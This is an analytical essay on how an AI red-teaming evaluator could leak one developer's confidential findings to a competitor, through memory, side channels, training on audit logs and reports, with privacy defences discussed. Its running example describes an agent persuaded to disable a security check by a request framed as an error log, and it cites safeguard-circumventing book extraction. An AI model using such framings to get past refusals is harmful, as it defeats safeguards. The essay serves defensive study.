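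Material that looks harmless can also leak information. Suppose the evaluator improves a test script at A by moving error-log prompts to the top. If a sub-agent at B loads the same script, the prompt order brings information about A's weakness into B's engagement, even though nobody thinks of the script as memory.

Some sessions have to compare competing developers. If an AI system used the raw evidence to write a comparison like METR's report on four developers, it would have every developer's secrets in a single context. It would be safer to grade each developer in a separate session and pass only the scores and approved findings to the session that compares them. The evaluator would then miss some connections, such as two companies' monitoring failing for the same reason, unless both companies had agreed to release that detail.

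### What response times and error messages reveal

Two engagements can also share computing infrastructure. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Privacy* that applications built on language models, like other computer systems, are vulnerable to side-channel attacks. In a side-channel attack, an outsider infers information from indirect signs, such as how long a reply takes, without reading any protected data.

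Prompt caching can reveal one customer's activity to another. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first word of its answer. To save time, a model provider may keep the results of that work and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the second answer starts sooner. If the provider shares its cache between customers, one customer can infer from an unusually quick start that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

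This reveals much less than a stolen transcript, because the observer must already know or guess the prompt's opening and can't tell from the timing who sent it. But an evaluator reuses long standard prompts, and a former client may have kept copies from its own audit. That client could perhaps work out that the evaluator was working with someone else, which METR's staff treat as confidential.

The provider can fix this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, so that one customer's prompts never speed up another's. It then has to repeat some computation, which costs money. An evaluator that runs all its engagements through one account still looks like a single customer, so it would also need to keep a separate cache for each engagement or turn caching off.

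Memory services can similarly reveal that a record exists. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own commercial service, MemClaw. It rejects any note that is too similar to one already stored, and in one test it rejected 206 of 400 notes. If such a check covered several clients' notes, a rejection during B's audit would suggest that another engagement had already produced nearly the same finding.

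Error messages can also leak information. If the software answers "access denied" to a request for one of A's records, it confirms that the record exists. Liu's system for personal assistants gives the same "not found" reply whether a record is missing or forbidden.

### Telling the evaluator to keep A's secrets

The easiest protection is to leave A's notes in memory and instruct the evaluator to keep them secret. Human consultants largely work this way, and it lets the evaluator keep everything it has learned. Its effectiveness depends on how reliably models follow such an instruction.

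*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) measured how well models judge which facts to pass on from memory. The researchers invented ten people, each with an average of 147 personal facts and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task under three attitudes to privacy, and the researchers used only labels that were the same under all three. Each model then wrote five messages per task with the person's whole memory in its prompt, and another model checked which facts appeared.

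A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a task where it didn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44.4% and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. GPT-4o leaked the least, at 14.8%, but its messages contained only 44% of the necessary facts, compared with 57% for GPT-5. In one example, a message to a company's benefits office included the case number of the employee's divorce.

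These percentages are high partly because the models had so many opportunities to leak. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Five attempts at each task raised the figure to 25.1%. If the chance of a leak on one occasion is p, the chance of at least one leak in n independent occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator with a 1% chance of using A's weakness in any one test would have about a 95% chance of using it at least once in an audit of 300 tests.

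When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to leave out unnecessary or private information, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Reasoning before answering was more promising, since it reduced leaks in a Qwen-3 model with almost no loss of necessary facts.

The models were better at choosing the right subject than at choosing the right details within it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts but leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. An evaluator has to make this finer distinction, because everything it remembers about A's coding agent is on the same subject as B's audit.

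*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a benchmark other than *CIMemories* for its main experiments, partly because many of the memories in *CIMemories* make sense only alongside others and much of the released data lacks labels. The models tested in *CIMemories* are also out of date, since the newest came out in 2025.

Kaneko and colleagues used four much newer models, two commercial (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and two with public weights (DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). Each model talked with 300 simulated users over 80 conversations. The users had 24 personal attributes, such as age, income and citizenship, taken from US census records. Software kept summaries of every conversation, but the assistant could read them only when memory was switched on. The researchers defined leakage as the share of attributes that a model could correctly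 infer from the summaries, with less weight on attributes that largely duplicate others.

Across the four models, memory raised leakage from 53.3% to 59.3%. A separate model also gave the answers produced with memory higher marks for helpfulness and for coherence with earlier conversations. The researchers then tried several protections on the two models with public weights. The table gives the averages for those two models, with marks out of five.

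| Condition | Responses mentioning an attribute | Leakage | Coherence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory switched off | 31% | 53% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Memory switched on, no protection | 54% | 58% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Memory, blocking messages that state an attribute | 44% | 53% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Memory, also blocking messages that hint at one | 32% | 47% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Memory, hiding attributes in the stored summaries | 39% | 51% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
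| Memory, with an instruction not to mention attributes | 12% | 53% | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Filtering the users' messages lowered both leakage and quality, and with the stricter filter the answers were no better than without memory. Hiding attributes in the summaries removed most of the gain in coherence. The best method was the plain instruction to the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. It reduced leakage to the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality.

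This is evidence from recent models that instructing assistants to be discreet helps. The assistants still mentioned attributes in 12% of their responses. The true failure rate is lower, because the instruction allowed them to mention anything the user had brought up, but the experiment doesn't show how much lower.

The instruction also let the assistant keep using what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in earlier conversations, which probably explains why the quality held up. For an evaluator, what it tried in earlier engagements is the information that must stay confidential. If an instruction forbade the evaluator from mentioning A's weakness but allowed it to use that knowledge, the report wouldn't mention the weakness, but the audit would still leak it.

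Both experiments concern personal data, and the leakage in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* is what one user's record reveals about that user. Neither experiment tests whether one customer's information reaches another. An evaluator has an easier task than these assistants in one respect, because it can follow a simple rule, "use nothing from A", whereas an assistant may properly tell a doctor something that it must keep from a landlord.

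In other respects the evaluator's task is harder. Mentioning a divorce would not improve a letter about benefits, but knowing A's weakness would improve B's audit, so the evaluator's goal of finding faults conflicts with its duty to keep A's information confidential. The checking model in *CIMemories* also counted only facts that a message stated in full, so a comparable test of evaluators would miss a leak that only changed the order of B's tests.

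Good results on such tests may not hold after retraining, either. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used *CIMemories* to show that harmless extra training for helpfulness can make a model share remembered details more freely. An operator that retrained its evaluator to be more thorough would have to test it for leaks again.

### Checking permission before the search

The other approach is to keep A's notes out of B's prompts altogether, so that the model can't repeat or act on them. Describing how it protects memory in its own products, Microsoft says deterministic software should control access to memory and warns that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". Filtering the finished answer is too late, because A's notes may already have influenced the choice of tests.

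Liu gives an exact rule for personal assistants. Each stored item m carries an audience, Aud(m), the set of people present when the assistant recorded it. Each new conversation C has a set of current viewers, V(C). The software may put the item into the prompt only if

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m),

which means that every current viewer already belonged to the item's audience. If the software can't establish who the viewers are, it assumes that everyone is watching and admits only public items.

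The audience for the March note would be A's safety team and the evaluation staff who worked with them. B's engineers are not part of that audience, so the evaluator would not use the note in B's audit. When A wants a repeat test after a repair, the audience is the same as before, so the evaluator can use all its notes from the first test.

Taken literally, the rule would admit A's note during most of B's audit, because nobody from B is watching while the evaluator works with B's model. The resulting tests would then go into B's report. The software should therefore count B as a viewer of every session whose results B will receive, even indirectly.

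Quality also depends on when the software applies the rule. Suppose the search first picks the five best matches and a filter then removes the forbidden ones. If all five come from A, the evaluator gets nothing, even though useful notes about B may have ranked sixth and seventh. Liu's system avoids this for its long-term summaries by searching only the permitted ones.

Liu's clean result in 79 synthetic scenarios follows from the rule itself, so it doesn't show how well such checks perform in a working service. Margalit and colleagues provide some evidence on that from MemClaw, where they set up four groups of six AI agents within one customer's account. One agent in each group stored two secrets containing canaries, one for its group and one for itself alone. Every agent then searched for every secret, with a filter that should have limited each search to the agent's own group.

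Of the 164 searches that should not have found a secret, 72 (44%) did. Of the 28 that should have found one, 4 missed it because the service ranks its results by similarity. In a second test on the same service, agents searched 80 times for facts belonging to another group and found none. It is unclear why the results differed so much, and even the second is compatible with a true leak rate of more than 4%.

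A second fault occurred when an agent requested a record directly by its identifier. The service identified the agent but ignored its identity when returning the record, so the agent could read other groups' records that its permissions should have blocked. The operators fixed the fault after Margalit and colleagues reported it. In a larger test the next day, all 36 forbidden reads failed and all 36 permitted reads between groups succeeded.

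The researchers were testing their own product and used only one customer's account, so they did not test whether the service keeps customers apart. An evaluator that gave each client a group inside one account would depend on the weaker boundary that failed in this test. Separate stores for each client would avoid this weakness.

The 44% for the permission filter and the 12% for the instruction measure different things, so they do not show that the filter works worse. The first is the share of forbidden searches that returned a secret, and the second is the share of responses that mentioned a personal attribute, sometimes with permission. The two kinds of failure also differ in how well an operator can repair them. An ordinary programming error caused the forbidden direct reads, and correcting it stopped all of them in the retest. When a model fails to follow an instruction in a few per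 cent of cases, the operator can lower the rate but cannot fix the fault by correcting a line of code.

So A should insist on a permission check and on canary tests of every path a note can take into a prompt. An instruction is still worth adding in case the check lets something through.

A check by client probably reduces audit quality less than the filters in the table did. Those filters removed information from the user's own record, whereas a check by client keeps everything the evaluator has learned about B and removes only what it learned elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse an audit gets without other clients' notes.

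Read strictly, Liu's rule would restrict general lessons most. If the evaluator distils one lesson from its work for A, B and a third developer, only people present at all three engagements could see it, and those are the evaluator's own staff. No client could benefit from the lesson, including the three that supplied it, until someone obtained their consent and released it.

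## Leaks through training on audit logs

A permission check can keep notes from developer A's audit out of developer B's only while those notes are stored as separate records. If the operator trains the evaluator on A's audit log, what the evaluator learns becomes part of the weights used in every later engagement, and the permission check can no longer withhold it.

The evidence on leaks through training comes from experiments on other language models, most of them small. None of these experiments trained an AI evaluator on the logs of competing clients.

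### Why an operator would want to train on them

Good training data for an evaluator is scarce. Public collections of attack prompts tend to contain tricks developers have already seen. A's log contains attacks that worked in March on a model nobody outside A can use, along with the attempts that failed. It also contains the judge model's scores and any corrections a specialist made to them, with the reasons.

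The operator can train on all of this. Successful attacks can serve as examples to imitate, and scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Corrections improve the judge. If the judge passed a reply that gave away half of a dangerous procedure and a specialist marked it as a failure, training on the correction makes the judge stricter. Corrections may also be the most revealing part of the log, since the specialist's reason may explain how A's safeguard works.

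### From A's log to B's audit

One exchange from the March log might travel like this.

1. A's agent refused to switch off a security check until the request came in error-log form. The operator's software keeps the exchange because the attack succeeded.
2. The software removes A's name and makes a training example. The input is the agent's refusal, and the desired output is the evaluator's next message, in error-log form.
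3. Training calculates how each weight would have to change to make that output more probable, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. In symbols, the weights θ become θ − η∇ℓ(θ), where the loss ℓ is −log of the probability the model gives the desired output, ∇ℓ (the gradient) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. This repeats over thousands of examples, often in several passes.
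4. In April, B's agent refuses a similar request. The situation resembles the training example, so the evaluator is now more likely to reply with an error-log prompt. It has no note to consult, and probably no way of telling where the idea came from.

Operators often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, a method known as LoRA. The additional weights store what the evaluator learned from developer A's audit logs just as well as the original weights would.

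Reinforcement learning can leak A's secret without the example in step 2. The evaluator invents attacks, and its reward depends on whether they work on A's model. The secret enters training through those rewards, so removing confidential text from the transcripts would not prevent the leak.

### Reproducing A's text

The most obvious danger is that the evaluator repeats something from A's log word for word. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the text that came before a secret in its training data and checking whether the model produces the secret. Du and colleagues report that earlier researchers extracted large amounts of training text from GPT-2, an early language model, by prompting it with many different openings. They also explain that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) exposes data more than the original training does, because the dataset is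 much smaller and the model often passes over it several times.

A model is much more likely to leak a secret that appears repeatedly in its fine-tuning data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data between one and 50 times. They tested Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It leaked none of them when each appeared once, 36% at five appearances and 90% at ten. Rates varied widely between models, and Gemma-3-1B leaked only 7.7% at 20 appearances and 61.7% at 50. VaultGemma-1B, whose developers had used a formal privacy method in its original training, still leaked 45.8% at 50, so the earlier protection did not extend to data added later.

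An audit log repeats a lot of text. If A's system prompt appears at the top of every transcript, an audit of 300 tests contains 300 copies of it. The operator can remove duplicates, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a tenfold difference in memorised output between models trained with and without duplicates. But repetition is harder to remove when the evaluator exploited the same weakness in 40 different wordings.

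The evaluator may memorize details from A's documents even if they appear only in its inputs and it is trained to produce only its own next message. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found a small leak in a similar situation in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned models on German hospital records in which patients' names appeared in the inputs but never in the desired outputs. When given the text before a name and the name's first letter, a small Llama model completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. These completions included only 15 different names in each case, and without the first letter the model completed just one, both before and after fine-tuning.

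Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, the secret was the answer the model had to give, which probably explains why repetition had such a strong effect there. For A, this suggests that an attack the evaluator learns to write is at greater risk of leaking than a document it only reads.

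The model's size and the distinctiveness of the text also matter, though less predictably. Older work found that memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of a model's size. Szep and colleagues found that larger models revealed more names even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number in models with 8 to 12 billion weights. According to *Beyond Frequency* (2025), earlier analyses showed that models preferentially memorise nouns, numbers and special characters, which puts project names and benchmark scores at greater risk. However, *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that sufficiently large models are less likely to memorise structurally complex sequences when these are repeated a moderate number of times. A long, irregular excerpt from A's source code might therefore be safer than the project's name.

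Safeguards on commercial models reduce extraction but don't rule it out. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in 2025 and extracted nearly complete books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. Their best attempts at the first Harry Potter novel recovered 77% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Well-known books appear many times on the internet, so these results are weak evidence of how much could be extracted from a log that a model saw in a single round of fine-tuning.

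A closer comparison is *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), in which Barbero, Gu and colleagues recovered data from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model particular skills. They sampled a million texts from OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and looked for the nearest match to each among the real examples. In one case the model reproduced a maths problem and its solution but changed the multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.70 for similarity of characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, but 0.99 for similarity of meaning. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what such models repeat. A search of B's report for A's exact wording could miss a leak in the same way.

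Barbero and colleagues also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning repeated training examples, although that method doesn't directly reward a model for reproducing its training questions. Training made the model about a million times more likely to produce some questions, raising the probability from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. When they trained a new model on examples extracted from OLMo 2, it matched the original on most benchmarks but was clearly worse at following instructions. A competitor able to sample freely from an evaluator could perhaps rebuild part of the evaluator's training set.

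An attacker would have trouble sampling freely from the evaluator, because the method requires control over the hidden formatting that separates turns in a conversation, which users of hosted models don't normally have. In the experiments with names and phone numbers, the attacker also had the text just before the secret, which B's staff would seldom have for A's documents. Word-for-word extraction is therefore probably a smaller danger for A than a change in how the evaluator works, which doesn't require an attacker.

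### Learning A's weakness as a habit

Extraction tests don't measure whether training on developer A's audit log makes the evaluator try A's weakness first in every audit, though a simple calculation shows that it easily could.

Suppose the evaluator knows 20 kinds of attack and tries each equally often, so error-log prompts make up 5% of its attempts. Against A's model, error-log prompts succeed 60% of the time and each of the other kinds succeeds 2% of the time. The operator keeps only the successes and trains the evaluator to imitate them. The share of error-log prompts among the successes is

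(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 61%.

An evaluator that imitated this set perfectly would use error-log prompts 61% of the time. Without the weakness in A's model, the share would have stayed at 5%. After training, the weakness therefore affects how often the evaluator uses these prompts in every later audit, and B can learn from that frequency as it can from any change in test order.

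Training on other clients' logs as well weakens the habit but doesn't remove it. If A is one of four clients with equally long audits, and every kind of attack succeeds 2% of the time at the other three, error-log prompts make up about 30% of all successes, still six times the original rate. If the other clients have the same weakness, that percentage rises again, but the habit then reveals much less about A.

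The habit may also persist after A has fixed the fault. Suppose B's model has no particular weakness and the operator next trains on successes from B's audit alone. Error-log prompts are now 61% of the attempts and succeed as often as any others, so they are also 61% of the successes, and training on those successes does not lower the share. B also gets a narrower audit, because most of the evaluator's attempts use an attack that works no better than the rest.

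Real training is messier than this, since operators can reward variety or use only part of a log. But the usual ways of cleaning data don't address the problem. Removing names doesn't change the proportions. Removing every error-log prompt would protect A, but it would also remove the most instructive examples, and the operator would first have to recognise which patterns were specific to A.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

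A more careful operator could train one copy of the evaluator on A's log, have that copy write harmless practice scenarios, delete anything that resembles an attack on A, and train the shared evaluator on what remains. A reader would find nothing of A's in those scenarios, but some of the copy's habits might still pass to the shared evaluator.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains more than numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and researchers then ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, it answers "cat" far more often than it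 did before training.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, as two copies of one evaluator would. On their account, the teacher's fondness for cats is a particular change to those weights, and that change also slightly alters which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers from the same starting weights moves partly in the direction of that change, and so picks up some of the fondness. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

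Later experiments have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 13% when the test had no system prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way of passing on behaviour.

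Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights. They also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin by varying what the two shared. They counted the students that named the target animal more readily than every student in a comparison group whose teachers had no preference for that animal. The table gives their results for number lists, mostly with small models called Pythia.

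| What teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

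This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require a common origin, though one usually makes it much stronger. Tang and colleagues also tried a training method in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. With that method, however, models with different origins passed on preferences about as well as copies of the same model. Ordinary prose can also carry a bias between model families. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a set of concise answers did this, and none of their defences reliably detected the bias in the data.

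The traits in these experiments were mostly preferences for an animal, a tree or a colour. A preference for error-log prompts is somewhat similar, so it might also transfer, but the experiments give no evidence that a student model could recover A's benchmark score or source code. Training directly on A's attacks would also teach that preference far more efficiently. The experiments mainly weaken the claim that a data set is safe because a careful reader finds nothing of A's in it.

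### When a client trains on the evaluation

Information can also reach a competitor's weights through the evaluator. B receives prompts, transcripts and verdicts from its audit and may train its model on them to correct the failures. If A's log influenced those prompts, that training draws on A's weaknesses without anyone at B knowing.

The best-documented case of evaluation data as training material is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It serves many competing developers at once, though its evaluators are people rather than an AI. A developer that connects its model to the site through its own API can collect every prompt sent to that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models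 together had received about 30%. Old prompts also help to predict new ones. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one base model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the mixture. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of a similar-sized Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. They also tested each version on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the Arena.

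| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. The data had made the model better at the kind of prompt the Arena contains, and Singh and colleagues did little to optimise the training. The result doesn't show how the model would have fared with human voters, because a language model judged the answers. It also doesn't show that any particular developer trained on its Arena data to climb the rankings. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

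In an AI audit, B would get the evaluator's verdicts as well as the prompts, and the verdicts show exactly which answers the evaluator accepts. A model trained on them could pass the next audit by matching the evaluator's preferences without becoming much safer. Singh and colleagues add that a developer could instead use the data to decide what other material to collect, which would be very hard for A to trace.

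The conflict is worse if the evaluator also sells training data. Scale AI, for example, has supplied training data to AI developers while running private leaderboards. Even if the company keeps its test questions out of the data it sells, the people who write the training answers may share tastes with the people who grade the tests, which would give customers' models an advantage. With an AI evaluator, the same weights might write the training answers and grade the tests. A's audit log would then help produce training data sold to A's competitors.

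### Differential privacy with the client as the unit

Differential privacy is the main formal method of limiting what a trained model reveals about its data. It compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ by one unit, which for an evaluator should be everything from one client. D contains A's log and D′ is the same collection without it. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the definition in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

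Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including A's log may multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The limit also covers any later use of the trained model that doesn't go back to the log. If ε and δ are both zero, the log makes no difference, which amounts to noninterference for a system with random output.

Suppose an evaluator trained without A's log would start B's audit with error-log prompts 5% of the time. Ignoring δ, the guarantee limits how much training on A's log can raise that rate.

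| ε | Largest permitted ratio, e^ε | Highest possible chance with A's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

(The last two figures come from applying the definition to the opposite event, that the evaluator opens with something else.) The guarantee gives A meaningful protection at ε = 1, but at ε = 5 it permits almost any change in behaviour.

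The standard way to achieve the guarantee, known as DP-SGD, alters step 3 of the path from A's log to B's audit. Training calculates a separate gradient g for each unit of data and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C, so that no unit can move the weights too far:

ĝ = g / max(1, |g| / C).

It then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and updates the weights with the result. The noise hides whether any single unit was in the training data.

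Clipping alone is not enough. In tests by Noor and colleagues, it delayed extraction in some models, but they still extracted every secret that appeared 50 times from a small Llama model, and they extracted more from Gemma-3-1B with clipping than without. When they added noise, at ε = 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across four models, but accuracy dropped sharply. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's score fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with noise, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 86% to 74%. Szep and colleagues also found that the method could reduce leaks considerably but made training unstable.

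These results are better than the formal guarantee because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible attack. They concern the recovery of email addresses and phone numbers, so they don't show that noise at this level would hide a habit.

#### Why one record is the wrong unit

Noor and colleagues protected individual training examples, as most such work does. But A's log contains thousands of examples that reflect the same weakness, so hiding any one of them does little to protect A. A model trained on the log can still learn the weakness from the rest.

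Chua and colleagues give a general rule for converting a guarantee for each example into one for a whole client. If the client contributes k examples, ε becomes kε and δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000 for each example, and A contributes ten examples, A's guarantee has ε = 10 and δ of about 0.13. With thirteen examples, δ is above 1, so the guarantee puts no limit on what can leak. Tighter rules exist for DP-SGD, but real contributions can be very large. In a collection of Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, half the senders had written about two emails or fewer, and one had written 5,049.

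They therefore tested a version that treats each sender as the unit. Training averages the gradients from one sender's emails, clips that average, and adds noise to the total. If an evaluator were trained this way, everything from A's engagement would go into a single clipped average, so 10,000 transcripts from A could move the weights no further than ten could.

#### Why a handful of clients is too few

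Protecting whole clients works best when there are many of them, and the Enron data had about 18,000 senders. Even so, when Chua and colleagues limited each sender to ten emails and used the conversion rule, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

An AI evaluator for frontier developers might have five clients. To get ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000 for each, the total noise in any one direction must have a standard deviation of about 3.7 times the maximum that a single client can contribute. This holds for any number of training steps if all five logs are used in every step. If all five logs contain exactly the same lesson, their combined contribution is 5 times that maximum, only slightly more than the noise.

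The noise also acts in every other direction the weights can move. With a million trainable weights, a modest number even for LoRA, its overall length is about 3.7 × √1,000,000, or 3,700, while the clients' combined push is at most 5. Some of the noise would do little harm, but because it is several hundred times larger than the push, the evaluator could learn very little. With eighteen thousand clients, the combined push could reach 18,000 against the same noise.

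Accepting a weaker guarantee hardly helps. At ε = 10, the required noise falls to about 0.5 in each direction, or 500 overall, which is still a hundred times the largest possible combined contribution from five clients. Training is therefore still poor, and the guarantee is practically empty because e^ε is about 22,000.

Operators with many clients can also add less noise by training on a random selection of them at each step, because nobody then knows whether A took part in a given step. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that this advantage may disappear when a few institutions train a model together, since all of them typically take part in every round. *ULDP-FL* (2023) reports that adding client-level noise to contributions from only a few institutions significantly reduces model quality.

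The allowance δ is also easy to set too high for a small group. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), practitioners usually set it well below 1/n, where n is the number of individuals. With five clients, 1/n is 20%, so a δ of 1% could follow this convention and still permit a procedure that published A's entire log one time in a hundred. An operator should base δ on the damage a complete leak would do, and keep it tiny even when there are few clients. Retraining on the same log also weakens the guarantee, because the privacy losses from successive rounds add up.

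Better mathematics won't remove the difficulty with five clients. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many clients have in common and hides what comes from only one. This matches the distinction between a general finding and a secret, but an evaluator with five clients has few findings that would still hold if any one of them were left out. The evaluator could instead practise on stand-in models with planted weaknesses, like those in *AuditBench*, or on examples that clients have released after fixing the fault. It could also promise not to train on audit logs, though A would have trouble checking that it kept the promise.

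## What the evaluator's tests, reports and warnings give away

An evaluator that keeps no notes about developer A and never trains on A's audit log can still pass A's information to developer B through its ordinary work. After A's audit, the people who maintain it may revise its standard tests or how it grades faults, or publish a report that covers both companies. Deleting more data would not solve this, because the information passes through the tests, grades and reports that clients want from an evaluator. The evidence in this section comes from evaluation organisations, where people make these decisions.

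### Tests and grades

B normally runs its own model during an audit, so it can record every prompt the evaluator sends. The order of the prompts is one clue to A's weakness, as the calculation in bits showed. B gets a clearer clue if it has hired the evaluator before. Suppose B's February audit contained twelve kinds of attack, and its April audit contains the same twelve plus error-log prompts. If B knows that the evaluator worked for A in March, it may suspect that the evaluator added those prompts because of what it found in A's model.

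The evaluator could instead update its tests on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, and mix attacks from public research with those that clients have agreed to release. B would see which attacks were new without knowing where any of them came from. But a useful attack might then take six months to reach the other clients, which is a long time if the fault it exploits is dangerous.

Evaluators can also limit what they hand over with the results. SecureBio, which tests whether models have dangerous biological capabilities, reports performance only as overall summary statistics and doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests. It does this to stop developers from optimising for particular tasks, but the same limits would also give B fewer clues about other clients. They work better for measuring what a model can do than for finding weaknesses, since B can't fix a fault that it sees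 only as part of a percentage.

Scores leak information when they compare B with other clients. Suppose the evaluator tells B that its coding agent scored 62, against an average of 74 for the evaluator's three clients. The three scores add up to 222, so the other two add up to 160. If one of those clients has published its score of 90, B can work out that A's confidential score is 70.

The wording of a severity grade can also reveal what an evaluator has seen at other developers. "Unusually severe" implies that it has seen milder cases elsewhere. If it lowers a fault from "high" to "medium" because the fault has become common, the developer being evaluated learns that competitors have it too. Advice can be just as revealing. When an evaluator recommends a filter and says it stops nine attacks in ten, the developer may wonder whether that figure came from tests on a competitor's model.

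A safer scale would rate the fault only within B's own system, by how much harm it could do, how much skill an attacker needs and how often the attack works. B would lose some useful context, because its managers might reasonably want to know whether the whole industry has the problem or only B does.

### Rankings, denials and silence

Under the confidentiality policy METR described in February 2026, its staff may comment on AI developers only from public information. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. The policy discourages them from making sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as that no lab is close to a certain capability. That remark would cover every unreleased model METR has seen, so developer B would learn something about developer A's next model. If a staff member made the remark in May and declined to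 repeat it in September, B would learn even more, because the refusal could suggest that a lab had since come close to the capability.

A public ranking of released models is fairly safe, because rivals can test those models themselves. The risk grows if the evaluator includes unreleased models, or uses what it knows about them to decide which tests should count. Readers may learn little from exact scores. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. Broad bands would give readers nearly as much information about which model is stronger while revealing less to rivals.

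Denials and refusals can also leak information, which is why METR's staff avoid confirming that they lack access to a model. An AI evaluator would face the same problem if B's staff asked whether error-log prompts had worked on anyone else's model. If it says "no" when the answer is no and "I can't discuss that" otherwise, B's staff can infer from a refusal that the answer is yes. The evaluator has to give the same answer in both cases, however many times a client rephrases the question.

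METR trains new staff with live mock questioning. An AI evaluator's operator could run the same exercise on a much larger scale, using invented clients, and compare the evaluator's answers when it has a secret to protect with its answers when it doesn't. The operator would also have to check the evaluator's actions, since B may learn as much from an omitted test or a declined engagement as from a careless answer. METR also warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets, where a bet could reflect inside knowledge.

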